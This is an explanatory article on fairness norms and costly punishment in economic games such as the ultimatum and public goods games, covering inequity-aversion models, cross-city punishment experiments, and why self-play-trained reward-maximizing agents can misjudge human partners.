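# Human fairness norms and costly punishment as a generalization gap for reward-maximizing agents

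## Why agents trained with each other can misjudge people

A social norm is a shared expectation about what people do and should do, and groups often back it with sanctions. Fairness norms concern how people divide gains and burdens. In short laboratory games played for real money, economists keep finding that many people will pay to uphold these norms. They turn down money because someone else would get too much of it, or spend their own earnings to reduce those of a person who took advantage of the group. The second behavior is called costly punishment, which means giving up one's own payoff to lower someone else's, and turning down an unfair offer has the same effect.

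Computer scientists also use games to train artificial agents. They commonly reward an agent for its own score and let it practice against other agents that learn in the same way. These partners have no reason to give up reward unless doing so brings them more later. An agent can become very good at dealing with them and still misjudge people, who sometimes give up money for nothing in return.

### The games and what people do in them

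In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 7 of the 21 proposers offered half, and the mean offer was 37% of the sum. In a second session a week later, with experienced players, the mean offer fell to 32% and responders rejected 5 of 21 offers.

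Hundreds of later experiments have produced much the same results. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4% on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. The offered share fell by less than six percentage points even between the smallest sum in the data and the largest (17.6% of a country's yearly output per head).

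The 16% figure understates how ready people are to reject, because most proposers never make the low offers that people reject. The acceptance curve, which gives the probability that responders accept each share offered, is more useful. Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50%, and that acceptance drops quickly toward zero below 20%. Reviews differ on how steep the drop is. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that responders reject only about half of offers below 20%.

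In the dictator game, one player splits a sum and the other cannot reject the split. Many people still give something, though usually less than they would offer in an ultimatum game. So a generous ultimatum offer can come from a taste for fairness or a fear of rejection, and Oosterbeek and colleagues report that proposers are commonly thought to be motivated by both.

In the public goods game with punishment, group members contribute to a shared pot, then may pay to reduce each other's earnings. Write aᵢ for what player i contributes, between 0 and 1. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r and divides it evenly among all n players, so that before any punishment player i earns

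payoffᵢ = (r/n) × (sum of all contributions) − aᵢ

With four players and r = 1.6, for example, each unit in the pot returns 0.4 to its contributor, a net loss of 0.6. If all four contribute one unit, each gains 0.6. If only three do, the free rider gains 1.2 and the contributors gain 0.2 each. People often contribute anyway, at least for a while, and some pay to punish those who do not.

Concern for the group's total can explain why people contribute against their own interest, but not why they reject ultimatum offers, since a rejection destroys money that both players could have had. Güth and Kocher therefore regard the ultimatum results as the deeper challenge to the assumption that people always maximize their own payoff. They add that the results are compatible with rationality in a broader sense, because a person may rationally pursue something besides money. Economists disagree about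 what that is, but one influential candidate is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. Fehr and Charness (2024) conclude from a review of the evidence that a large majority of individuals have some sort of social preferences.

### What selfish players would do

The usual prediction for selfish players comes from backward induction, which means solving the last move first. Suppose the responder faces an offer y greater than zero. Accepting brings y and rejecting brings nothing, so a selfish responder accepts. The proposer can work this out in advance and therefore offers the smallest positive amount. With $20 to divide in units of $1, as Henrich (2000) works it through, the proposer offers $1 and keeps $19. (At an offer of exactly zero the responder is indifferent, so an accepted offer of zero is a solution as well. Nothing much hangs on it.)

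The same logic applies to the public goods game when strangers play it once. Punishing costs the punisher money and earns nothing back, so no selfish player punishes in the last stage. Selfish players who expect this have no reason to fear punishment, and they contribute nothing when r/n is below 1.

But selfishness alone does not guarantee the minimum offer. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In the ultimatum game, every split is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. For any amount y* from zero to the whole sum p, one such equilibrium has the proposer offer exactly y* and the responder accept offers of y* or more and reject anything lower.

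- The proposer cannot gain. A higher offer leaves less to keep, and a lower one meets rejection and earns zero, which is no better than p − y*.
- The responder cannot gain either. Rejecting y* would bring zero, and a different reply to lower offers would change nothing, because the proposer never makes them.

A stricter requirement, subgame perfection, rules out most of these equilibria. Each player's strategy must also be optimal at points that play never reaches. *Ultimatum game* (Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan, 2023) shows the difference in a version with only two possible offers. Suppose these are 2 and 5 out of 10. In one equilibrium, the proposer offers 2 and the responder would accept either offer. In the other, the proposer offers 5 because the responder would reject 2. Only the first is subgame perfect, because a selfish responder would lose by carrying out the threat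 to reject 2.

A responder that learns from experience gets feedback only on the offers it receives. If proposers stop making low offers early in training, the responder gets little feedback that would teach it to accept them. The behavior a pair of learners settles on can therefore depend on the course of training, even if each agent maximizes only its own reward.

### Reward maximizers and self-play

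A reward maximizer is an agent whose training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, only to increase its own expected reward. Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error. One standard algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table of scores. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, and after each round the algorithm revises the entry it has just used:

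Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) × Q(s, a) + η × [reward + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate η sets how fast new experience overwrites old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future reward counts. The agent usually takes the action with the highest score but occasionally tries one at random. The formula doesn't include the partner's payoff, so a partner matters only insofar as its behavior affects the agent's own reward.

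In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, each aiming at a best response, which is the policy with the highest expected return against a given set of partners. In self-play, those partners are copies or past versions of the agent itself, which are easy to produce and can play indefinitely. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play algorithms provably converge to a minimax equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In a balanced game, a player at that equilibrium does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Chess and Go programs therefore don't need any knowledge of how people play.

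The guarantee no longer holds when agents need to cooperate, and Bakhtin and colleagues stress that even infinite computing power would not restore it. There may be many workable conventions for cooperating, and people use only a few of them. Their clearest example is language. Agents that invented a way of communicating from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English, and would be of little use to an English speaker. The problem also appears without language, for instance in the board game Diplomacy.

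The guarantee doesn't cover the ultimatum game either. A rejection leaves both players with nothing, so one player's loss is not the other's gain, and the proposer's earnings depend on which offers the responder turns down. An offer of 1 out of 10 is excellent against a partner that accepts everything but close to worthless against people.

Self-play does not always lead to the minimum offer, though. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two Q-learners play the ultimatum game for 100 million rounds before taking measurements. The learners took turns as proposer and responder. The proposer could offer 30%, 50% or 80% of the sum, and the responder could demand the same shares. Both could base their choices on the previous round's offer and demand. Learners that forgot slowly and valued the future (η = 0.1, γ = 0.9) mostly settled on equal splits. Forgetful or short-sighted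 learners mostly settled on 30%.

The agents settle on a split through a kind of haggling. A far-sighted responder that has been getting 30% tries demanding 50%, and loses some reward while the proposer refuses. If the proposer gives in, both earn steadily from the equal split and stay there. If not, the responder goes back to accepting 30%, and that split becomes stable. Fair choices took over almost entirely when the low option was 10%, but were only about as common as low choices when it was 45%.

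Rejecting an offer can increase a reward maximizer's total reward when the same partner comes back. This qualifies the textbook prediction, but it does not cover a person who rejects a stranger's offer in a single round, with no later round to recoup the loss. Zheng and colleagues also compare their learners with human responders because both rejected lower offers more often. The comparison is looser than it looks because they changed the low option between sets of runs, so each point on their curve comes from learners that had a different set of options. By contrast, a human acceptance curve describes how one population responds to many different offers.

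### The generalization gap

The cost of misjudging people can be given a number. The generalization gap is the return an agent loses with human partners by playing what it learned among artificial ones instead of a best response to those humans. If R(π, H) stands for the expected return of policy π with human partners H, then

gap = (highest R(π, H) over all policies π) − R(learned policy, H)

The gap is never negative, and it is zero when the learned policy happens to be a best response to people.

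In this example, a proposer divides 10 units, and people accept offers of 1 to 5 with the probabilities in the second column, which are invented for illustration. The expected return is the amount the proposer keeps times the probability of acceptance.

| Offer | Probability of acceptance | Proposer keeps | Expected return | Loss against best offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 | 4.62 |
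| 2 | 0.50 | 8 | 4.00 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7 | 5.25 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 6 | 5.52 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 5 | 4.90 | 0.62 |

The best offer is 4, which earns 5.52 per game with people. An agent that learned to offer 1, because its training partners accepted anything positive, earns 0.90, so its generalization gap is 4.62. Its score drops by more than that, from 9 per game in training to 0.90 with people, but no policy could have earned the other 3.48 of that 8.10 drop from people.

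The exact optimum depends on the invented numbers. If 79% of people accepted an offer of 3, instead of 75%, then 3 would narrowly beat 4. The conclusion that an offer of 1 does worse than 4 is much less sensitive to them, since more than 61% of people would have to accept 1 for it to earn more. Güth and Kocher report a similar pattern in real data, where, given actual rejection rates, proposers earn the most by offering either an equal split or around 40%. People can evidently make the self-play agent's mistake without any self-play, since Güth and Kocher also mention that some human participants reason by backward induction and more often than not fail to reach an agreement because they overlooked that others might not accept the result.

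A generalization gap is different from a gap in motives, which is a difference between what the agent values and what people value. A selfish proposer with the right acceptance curve offers 4 and has no generalization gap. On the same curve, an agent that settled on the stingy offer of 3 loses less money than one that settled on the equal split. In the dictator game, a selfish agent keeps everything, which is the highest return possible, so its generalization gap is zero even though its motives are far from a generous person's. A selfish responder that accepts 2 out of 10 from a stranger in a single round also loses nothing, though many people would have refused.

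Giving an agent a fairness motive does not reliably make it act like people who have one. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) had two Q-learners play a repeated ultimatum game. Both received a second reward whenever their payoffs were equal, and the study varied the weight of that reward against money. With no weight on it, proposer and responder each chose the 50% option about 85% of the time. As the weight rose, proposers moved toward offering half in every round. Responders rewarded only with money mostly held out for half, but at intermediate weights most would have accepted 30%, which proposers no longer offered.

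## Inequity aversion: the model and its predictions

Zhang and colleagues' learners received extra reward only when the two payoffs were exactly equal. In most economic models of inequity aversion, the size of the gap also matters, as does whether a person has more or less than the other. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, expressed this as a utility function with two parameters per person. They wanted a single model to explain why people reject unfair offers in one game and act selfishly in another.

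### The utility function

With two players, i and j, who earn xᵢ and xⱼ, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The first term is player i's own money, which is all a selfish person cares about. The second subtracts αᵢ for every unit by which i earns less than j, so α measures how much i dislikes being behind, or disadvantageous inequity aversion. The third subtracts βᵢ for every unit by which i earns more than j, so β measures how much i dislikes being ahead, or advantageous inequity aversion. If the proposer keeps 8 and the responder accepts 2, a responder with α = 1 gets a utility of 2 − 6 = −4, and a proposer with β = 0.25 gets 8 − 1.5 = 6.5.

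In a group of n players, player i compares their payoff with that of each other player. The model adds up the gaps where i is behind and, separately, the gaps where i is ahead, then divides each sum by n − 1 so that the weight of inequality does not grow with group size. Player i does not care about inequality among the others.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1, and no larger than α. A player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With β = 1, that player would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up one dollar if doing so reduces the other player's payoff by at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is 2 dollars for α = 1 and 1.25 dollars for α = 4.

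Fehr and Schmidt admit that some people enjoy being ahead (β below 0), but argue that such people hardly affect the results in the games they study. With β at 0 or above, nobody has a reason to pay to lower the income of someone who already earns less, so the model cannot produce antisocial punishment.

The formula also takes equal payoffs as the fair outcome. This is reasonable in a laboratory, where strangers get their roles at random, but less obviously so elsewhere. Fehr and Schmidt mention interviews in which workers at non-unionized firms compared their pay with their colleagues' pay and the firm's earnings, but never with pay at other firms.

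### Rejections and gifts

Suppose the sum is 1 and the proposer offers a share s below one half. The responder is behind by 1 − 2s, so accepting gives a utility of s − α(1 − 2s) and rejecting gives 0. The responder therefore rejects when

s < α / (1 + 2α)

The smallest share a responder will accept is 0.25 for α = 0.5, 0.33 for α = 1 and 0.44 for α = 4. It approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it. Even a mild dislike of being behind, with α = 1/3, leads a responder to reject any offer below a fifth. Responders accept every offer of half or more, because they would lose too much money for the equality that rejecting brings.

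The dictator game depends on β instead. A dictator who gives a share s of up to one half has a utility of

(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = 1 − β + (2β − 1)s

This is a straight line in s. It slopes upward if β is above 1/2, so the dictator gives half, and downward if β is below 1/2, so the dictator gives nothing. Only a dictator with β of exactly 1/2 would be content to give any amount in between.

Real dictators often give an amount between nothing and half. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20% gave nothing, 20% gave half, and 60% gave something in between. In another, 40% gave nothing, 40% gave half, and 20% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt accept that these data refute the prediction and attribute the failure to the assumption that the loss is linear in the gap. If large gaps bother people disproportionately, a dictator may give until the gap is tolerable. For example,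 if the loss from being ahead is b times the square of the gap, the best gift is 1/2 − 1/(8b) of the sum when b is above 1/4, or a quarter of the sum when b = 0.5. But this formula predicts that nobody gives exactly half, because very small gaps cause almost no loss, so a formula that fits all the dictators needs both a linear and a squared part.

Competition greatly changes the model's predictions, even if nobody's preferences change. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment, run in four countries, in which nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept only the best one. After five or six rounds, the responder was getting almost the whole sum. A proposer who dislikes inequality cannot prevent it in this game, because somebody else will win with a higher offer, and outbidding the others at least earns some money. Something similar happens when several responders compete for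 one proposer's offer, because if one of them will accept anything, the others gain nothing by refusing. But a lone responder can always make the outcome equal by rejecting the offer, which leaves both players with zero. An agent that saw people accept tiny shares in a market would therefore be wrong to conclude that they would also accept them in a two-person negotiation.

### Setting the parameters

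Fehr and Schmidt first chose a few values of α that roughly matched the rejections in earlier ultimatum experiments, rather than measuring α and β for each person. They assigned α = 4 to 10% of the population, because some people reject offers even very close to half. They assigned α = 1 to the 30% who insist on at least a third, α = 0.5 to the 30% who insist on at least a quarter, and α = 0 to the remaining 30%, who accept any positive offer.

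These four types imply an acceptance curve, and with it the return that a selfish proposer can expect from each offer:

| Offer | Responders who accept | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 30% | about 0.30 |
| 1/4 | 60% | 0.45 |
| 1/3 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 4/9 | 100% | 0.56 |
| 1/2 | 100% | 0.50 |

A completely selfish proposer who knows the curve offers a third of the sum. An agent that learned to offer the minimum would earn half as much, so the generalization gap is 0.30 of the sum.

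Proposers who dislike being ahead offer more. For a given β, an offer of 1/3 yields an expected utility of 0.9 × (2/3 − β/3), and an offer of 4/9 yields 5/9 − β/9. The two are equal at β ≈ 0.235, so proposers with a β above that value prefer to offer 4/9, and those with a β above 0.5 offer half. In experiments, about 30% of proposers offer less than 0.4, 30% offer between 0.4 and 0.5, and 40% offer an equal split. Fehr and Schmidt accordingly gave β = 0 to 30% of people, β = 0.25 to 30% and β = 0.6 to 40%.

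The curve probably overstates how many people accept very small offers. It puts their share at 30%, whereas Güth and Kocher report that acceptance falls toward zero. The parameters also come from the ultimatum game, so matching that game is weak evidence for them. Testing them in other games is more informative.

In the public goods game with four players and a return of 0.4 per unit, contributing one unit costs the contributor a net 0.6. Reducing their lead over the others is worth at most β to them, so people with β below 0.6 contribute nothing unless they fear punishment. The model therefore predicts very little cooperation without punishment, and in the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of subjects contributed nothing in the last round. When players can punish each other, one or two people can sustain full contributions if they dislike being behind enough to pay to bring a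 free rider's income down to their own. Fehr and Schmidt calculate a 61% chance that a random group of four contains enough such people. They compare this with an experiment in which roughly 80% of subjects contributed everything in the last round.

The 61% depends heavily on two assumptions, though. Ultimatum offers show only that about 40% of people have a β above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt set it at 0.6 for this group, the lowest value that works in their calculation. With 0.55, nobody would qualify as an enforcer. They also assumed that α and β are perfectly correlated, so that everyone with an α of 1 or more has a β of 0.6. If the two parameters were independent, with the same share of people at each value, the chance of finding enough enforcers would drop to about 24%. Fehr and Schmidt call the comparison across games rather crude.

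### Other accounts of what people care about

In 2000, Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a closely related model, in which people care about their own money and their share of the total. With two players, caring about one's share is nearly the same as caring about the gap, and Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) note in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* that both models have the same implications in their four two-player games.

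The models come apart in larger groups. Recall the public goods example in which three players contribute and one does not, so that the free rider gains 1.2 and the contributors gain 0.2 each. A contributor who cares only about their share of the total 1.8 can raise it by destroying someone else's income, but it makes no difference whose. Fehr and Schmidt object that such a person would be as willing to punish a fellow contributor as the free rider, while in experiments contributors mostly punish free riders. They also object that small departures from equality cost nothing at the margin in Bolton and Ockenfels's model, so nobody who wants more money would give exactly half in the dictator game. (The squared loss above has the same problem.)

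Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin argued in 2002 that people also care about efficiency, meaning the total that everyone earns, and about maximin, meaning the payoff of whoever has least. These motives can be mistaken for inequity aversion. Someone who is ahead and gives money away may dislike the gap, or may want the poorer person to have more. The motives are easier to tell apart when a person is behind. Suppose you can either give both players 5, or take 5 yourself and give the other player 9. An inequity-averse person chooses the equal payoffs, a person who cares about efficiency chooses the larger total, and a person who cares only about the lower payoff is indifferent.

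Blanco and colleagues show that, with two players, α and β can reflect a concern for efficiency. Someone who has no aversion to inequality but values each unit of the total payoff at 0.5 makes the same choices as someone with α = −0.25 and β = 0.25. Such a person never rejects a positive ultimatum offer. To account for rejections, Charness and Rabin extended their basic model so that people stop caring about a player who has misbehaved.

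That extension adds reciprocity, the wish to be kind to people who are kind and to hurt people who are not. Rabin had already modeled reciprocity in 1993, with people judging an action by the intention behind it. If a proposer chooses to give you less than a fair share, you see the intention as hostile and get satisfaction from hurting the proposer in return. The mathematics is more complicated because a player's utility depends on beliefs about what others meant to do as well as on what everyone earns. Fehr and Schmidt point out that Rabin's version covers only two players who move at the same time. It can give odd results in games where one player moves first, such as the second player cooperating even after the first has defected.

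Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out of their model to keep it simple, but they do not deny that intentions matter. They suggest that α and β can stand in for concerns about intentions. People usually infer a bad intention from an unequal split, so someone who wants to punish bad intentions will often act just like someone who dislikes having less than others.

### The same offer with different alternatives

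To separate the effect of intentions from that of outcomes, an experimenter has to keep the split the same and change what responders can infer from it about the proposer. Sally Blount did this in 1995 by having a random device make some of the offers. Fehr and Schmidt report that some responders rejected unequal offers even when they knew chance had produced them, but that responders insisted on significantly more when a person had chosen the offer.

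In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) used mini-ultimatum games in which a human proposer had a restricted choice of splits, and they varied the alternatives. An offer of 2 out of 10 looks greedy if the proposer's only other option was 5 each, but it looks like the kindest available choice if the only other option was to keep all 10. Responders rejected this same offer at significantly different rates depending on the alternative. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, explain that the rejection rate was higher when the proposer could have chosen something friendlier.

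A model in which utility depends only on outcomes cannot produce this pattern. For a responder with the Fehr–Schmidt utility function, accepting 2 out of 10 is worth 2 − 6α and rejecting is worth 0, so the responder rejects if α is above 1/3, regardless of what else the proposer could have offered. With Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution of α, the model predicts that 70% of responders reject the 8/2 split. Other values of α or a curved loss function would change that percentage, but it still wouldn't depend on the proposer's alternative. The rejection rate predicted by Bolton and Ockenfels's model doesn't depend on the alternative either.

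Reading α as a stand-in for intentions doesn't help much either. Fehr and Schmidt expected the parameters to differ between offers made by people and offers made by chance, but to stay constant across games in which people choose the offers. People chose the offers in the mini-ultimatum games, yet rejection rates still changed with the proposer's options.

Outcomes still matter. Falk and Fischbacher describe an experiment in which most people reciprocated to some extent even when chance had determined the other player's action, although significantly less than when the player had decided. Fehr and Schmidt cite two studies from 1997 that found no sign of intention-driven reciprocity. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) still described the role of intentions as the most controversial question in modeling fairness preferences. An agent that has to predict rejections needs more information than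 the share on offer. An acceptance curve from games in which the proposer could offer any amount may overstate how often people reject a low offer from someone who could not have offered more.

### The dispute over the evidence

The sharpest criticism of the Fehr–Schmidt model concerned its evidence. Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, attacked the quality of the argument in two of Fehr and Schmidt's papers. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, charged that Fehr and Schmidt's data did not support their claims, and used the model as a case study of why experimental economists should tighten their standards.

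Fehr and Schmidt (2010), in *On inequity aversion*, replied that the criticism was unsubstantiated. Eckel and Gintis (2010) defended them by citing many experiments in which people seem to care about inequality. Binmore and Shaked responded that neither reply had challenged any of their factual claims, which they took as an implicit admission that those claims were right.

That inference is a stretch, since one can leave a fact unchallenged and still reject the conclusion someone draws from it. But Eckel and Gintis's defense doesn't settle the matter either. People may well dislike inequality even if no single set of α and β values taken from ultimatum games predicts what they do in other games. The 61% calculation is weak evidence that such a set exists, because its success depends so much on β being 0.6 rather than 0.55. In their original paper, Fehr and Schmidt had suggested a better test,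 estimating each person's parameters in one game and seeing whether they predict that person's choices in another.

### The same people in several games

Blanco and colleagues ran such a test in 2005 with 72 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, none of them economists. Each student played four two-person games once each and learned no results until the end, when the experimenters paid them for one game picked at random. The analysis covers the 61 students whose choices gave a clear value for both parameters.

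The experimenters measured α by asking each student which splits of £20 they would accept as a responder. They measured β with a modified dictator game, in which students repeatedly chose either to keep £20 and leave the other player nothing or to have both players receive £x, with x running from 0 to 20. A student who is indifferent between the two options has β = 1 − x/20, so one who switches to the equal payoff between £10 and £11 has a β of about 0.475.

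The distribution of α was close to the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed, with no statistically significant difference. The β values were higher, with 56% of students at 0.5 or above instead of the assumed 40%. But α and β were not correlated (−0.03), which contradicts the perfect correlation behind the 61% figure. Also, 23 of the 61 students had a β larger than their α, which goes against the assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

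Blanco and colleagues then used the measured values to predict four other decisions: the offer in the ultimatum game, the contribution in a two-player public goods game with a return of 0.7 per pound, and both moves in a sequential prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player cooperates or defects and the other responds. Both earn £14 if both cooperate and £10 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector earns £17 and the cooperator £7.

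| Prediction | Whole sample | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Offer half if β > 0.5 | 33 had such a β; 29 offered half | 18 of 33 with high β offered half, and 11 of 26 with low β |
| Contribute nothing if β < 0.3 | 20 had such a β; 17 contributed nothing | 7 of 20 with low β contributed nothing, and 10 of 41 with higher β |
| Cooperate as first mover if α < 0.52 | 30 had such an α; 21 cooperated | 10 of 30 with low α cooperated, and 11 of 31 with higher α |
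| Defect after the other cooperates if β < 0.3 | 20 had such a β; 38 defected | 16 of 20 with low β defected, and 22 of 41 with higher β |

(The prediction for first movers assumes that they know how β is distributed among the other players.)

In the first three rows, the model predicts the totals roughly correctly, but knowing a student's α or β tells us little about whether that student will offer half, contribute, or cooperate first. Only the response to cooperation shows the opposite pattern. The model badly underestimates how many people defect, but students with a low β were more likely to do so, as it predicts.

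Students who cooperated in response to cooperation also tended to make higher ultimatum offers, contribute more to the public good and cooperate as first movers, so their choices weren't random. Blanco and colleagues suggest that different motives matter in different games, and that the Fehr–Schmidt formula can match the behavior each motive produces even if a person doesn't have them all to the same degree. They suspect that reciprocity, and the expectation of it, explains contributions and ultimatum offers better than a dislike of inequality does.

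Their test is demanding because Fehr and Schmidt meant their model to describe behavior after people have had some practice, and used data from final rounds where they could, whereas these students played each game once. Some students may also have had mistaken beliefs about what others would do. But such beliefs can't explain the model's error in predicting how many second players defect after the first player cooperates, since second players already know the first player's move.

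Blanco and colleagues also fitted a single α and β to the whole sample, allowing for errors in people's choices, and got α = 0.91 and β = 0.38, close to the 1999 distribution's averages of 0.85 and 0.315. In 2000, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had estimated a similar α of 0.86 from seven bargaining games, but they needed two very different values of β, 0.66 for proposers and 0.12 for responders.

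The agreement on α is encouraging, but the error parameter in Blanco and colleagues' fit is so large that the model predicts people will choose an option worth £5 more in utility than the alternative only about 59% of the time. Part of this error reflects differences between people, which a single α and β cannot capture. Averages can also mislead, because a person with β = 0.38 would give nothing in the standard dictator game, while more than half of these students had a β high enough to give half.

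## Costly punishment of free riders and of cooperators

An inequity-averse person may pay to punish someone who earns more than they do, which in a public goods game means someone who contributed less. In experiments, many people do punish free riders, including ones they will never meet again. But some people also pay to punish those who contributed as much as they did or more, which Fehr and Schmidt's model cannot easily explain.

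### Punishing free riders

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) studied 112 students at the University of Zurich. In each round, the four members of a group received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a shared project. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member, as in the earlier four-player example. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In some sessions, groups stayed together throughout ("partners"), while in others the experimenters formed new groups at random each round ("strangers").

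In the punishment rounds, students saw what the others had contributed and could give each of them up to ten points. Each point took away 10% of what the target had earned in that round. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, but later ones cost more, and all ten cost 30 tokens. Suppose a free rider contributes nothing and the other three members each contribute all 20 of their tokens. The free rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 tokens, and the others earn 24 each. Each point against the free rider then removes 4.4 tokens, but the first costs the punisher 1 token and the tenth costs 5.

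Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were much higher with punishment:

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Among students who first played without punishment, contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible. They evidently expected others to punish low contributors, and others did. A partner who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the average of the other three received 6.8 punishment points on average, which removed about 68% of that round's earnings.

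Partners might punish because they hope to gain from higher contributions later, but strangers have almost no such reason. A longer version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999), also covers two sessions in which no two students met more than once in either condition. Students in these sessions punished free riders about as heavily as the strangers did, and some still punished in the last round. Fehr and Gächter think the motive is anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine contributing 16 tokens in a group where two members gave 14 and 18 and the fourth gave only 2. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students' anger at the fourth member averaged 5.7. When they imagined that they and the other two had given only 3 to 7 tokens, the average fell to 3.8.

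In 2002, Fehr and Gächter published another experiment, with a simpler price for punishment. According to a textbook figure, Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, players paid one unit of money to take three from another player. Contributions again rose from round to round with punishment and fell without it. Fehr and Gächter called the behavior altruistic punishment because the punisher pays and the free rider's later partners benefit. In *Homo homini lupus?*, Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) keep the term but doubt that punishers mean to help anyone.

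Punishment costs both the punisher and the punished money, so it doesn't always make a group richer. In the first round, the Zurich groups earned roughly 40% less with punishment than without. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and strangers only in the last two rounds. By the last round, the gain was about 20% for partners and 10% for strangers. Groups had to spend money on some actual punishment before the threat became credible enough to work with little further spending.

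An agent that had learned in self-play to contribute nothing would do badly among the Zurich partners. If the other three contribute 17 tokens each, it earns 40.4 before punishment and about 13 after punishment removes 68% of that. It would earn 30.2 by contributing 17 itself if it escaped punishment, so the generalization gap is about 17 tokens per round.

### The same game in sixteen cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates of similar age, mostly middle class, in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The endowment and the return were the same as in Zurich. A punishment point cost 1 token and removed 3, and nobody learned who had punished them.

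Herrmann and colleagues define antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. The group's average contribution doesn't matter, so a student who gave 5 tokens and punishes one who gave 6 is punishing antisocially, even if the other two group members gave 20.

Students in all 16 cities punished antisocially to some extent, but the amount varied much more between cities than punishment of free riders did. In some cities they punished contributors as harshly as free riders, while in others they hardly punished contributors at all. The table lists the cities from most to least antisocial punishment, with average contributions out of 20.

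| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
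| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions at least weakly significantly in 11 cities and had no significant effect in the other five. The rank correlation between a city's antisocial punishment and its average contribution when punishment was possible was −0.90. Some of this difference existed before anyone had punished, since cities that later had more antisocial punishment also contributed less in the first round. But within the same city, groups with more antisocial punishment also contributed less in later rounds, and groups that punished free riders more contributed more.

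Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total earnings, and each punishment point removes 4 (1 from the punisher and 3 from the target). With punishment, a Boston group contributed about 35 more tokens per round, which added about 21 to its earnings. Punishment therefore left the group poorer only if its members assigned more than about five points per round. For a Dnipropetrovsk group, the threshold was less than a fifth of a point. In Muscat, Athens and Riyadh, average contributions did not rise, so nothing offset the losses from punishment.

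These prices also determine when a selfish agent profits from contributing. Contributing one more token costs it 0.6, and each punishment point it receives costs it 3. Within a single round, contributing the token is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the agent's expected punishment by more than 0.2 points. Where people punish contributors as harshly as free riders, contributing does not reduce expected punishment. A policy that is close to a best response in Boston can therefore lose money elsewhere, even though the rules are identical.

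Herrmann and colleagues looked for national differences that might explain the pattern. They measured norms of civic cooperation with a survey that asks how justified people consider tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and the rule of law with an index that covers contract enforcement, the police, the courts and crime. Antisocial punishment was harsher where civic norms or the rule of law were weaker, and both relationships remained significant when the regression included both measures. Punishment of free riders was harsher where civic norms were stronger, but it had no clear relationship with the rule of law.

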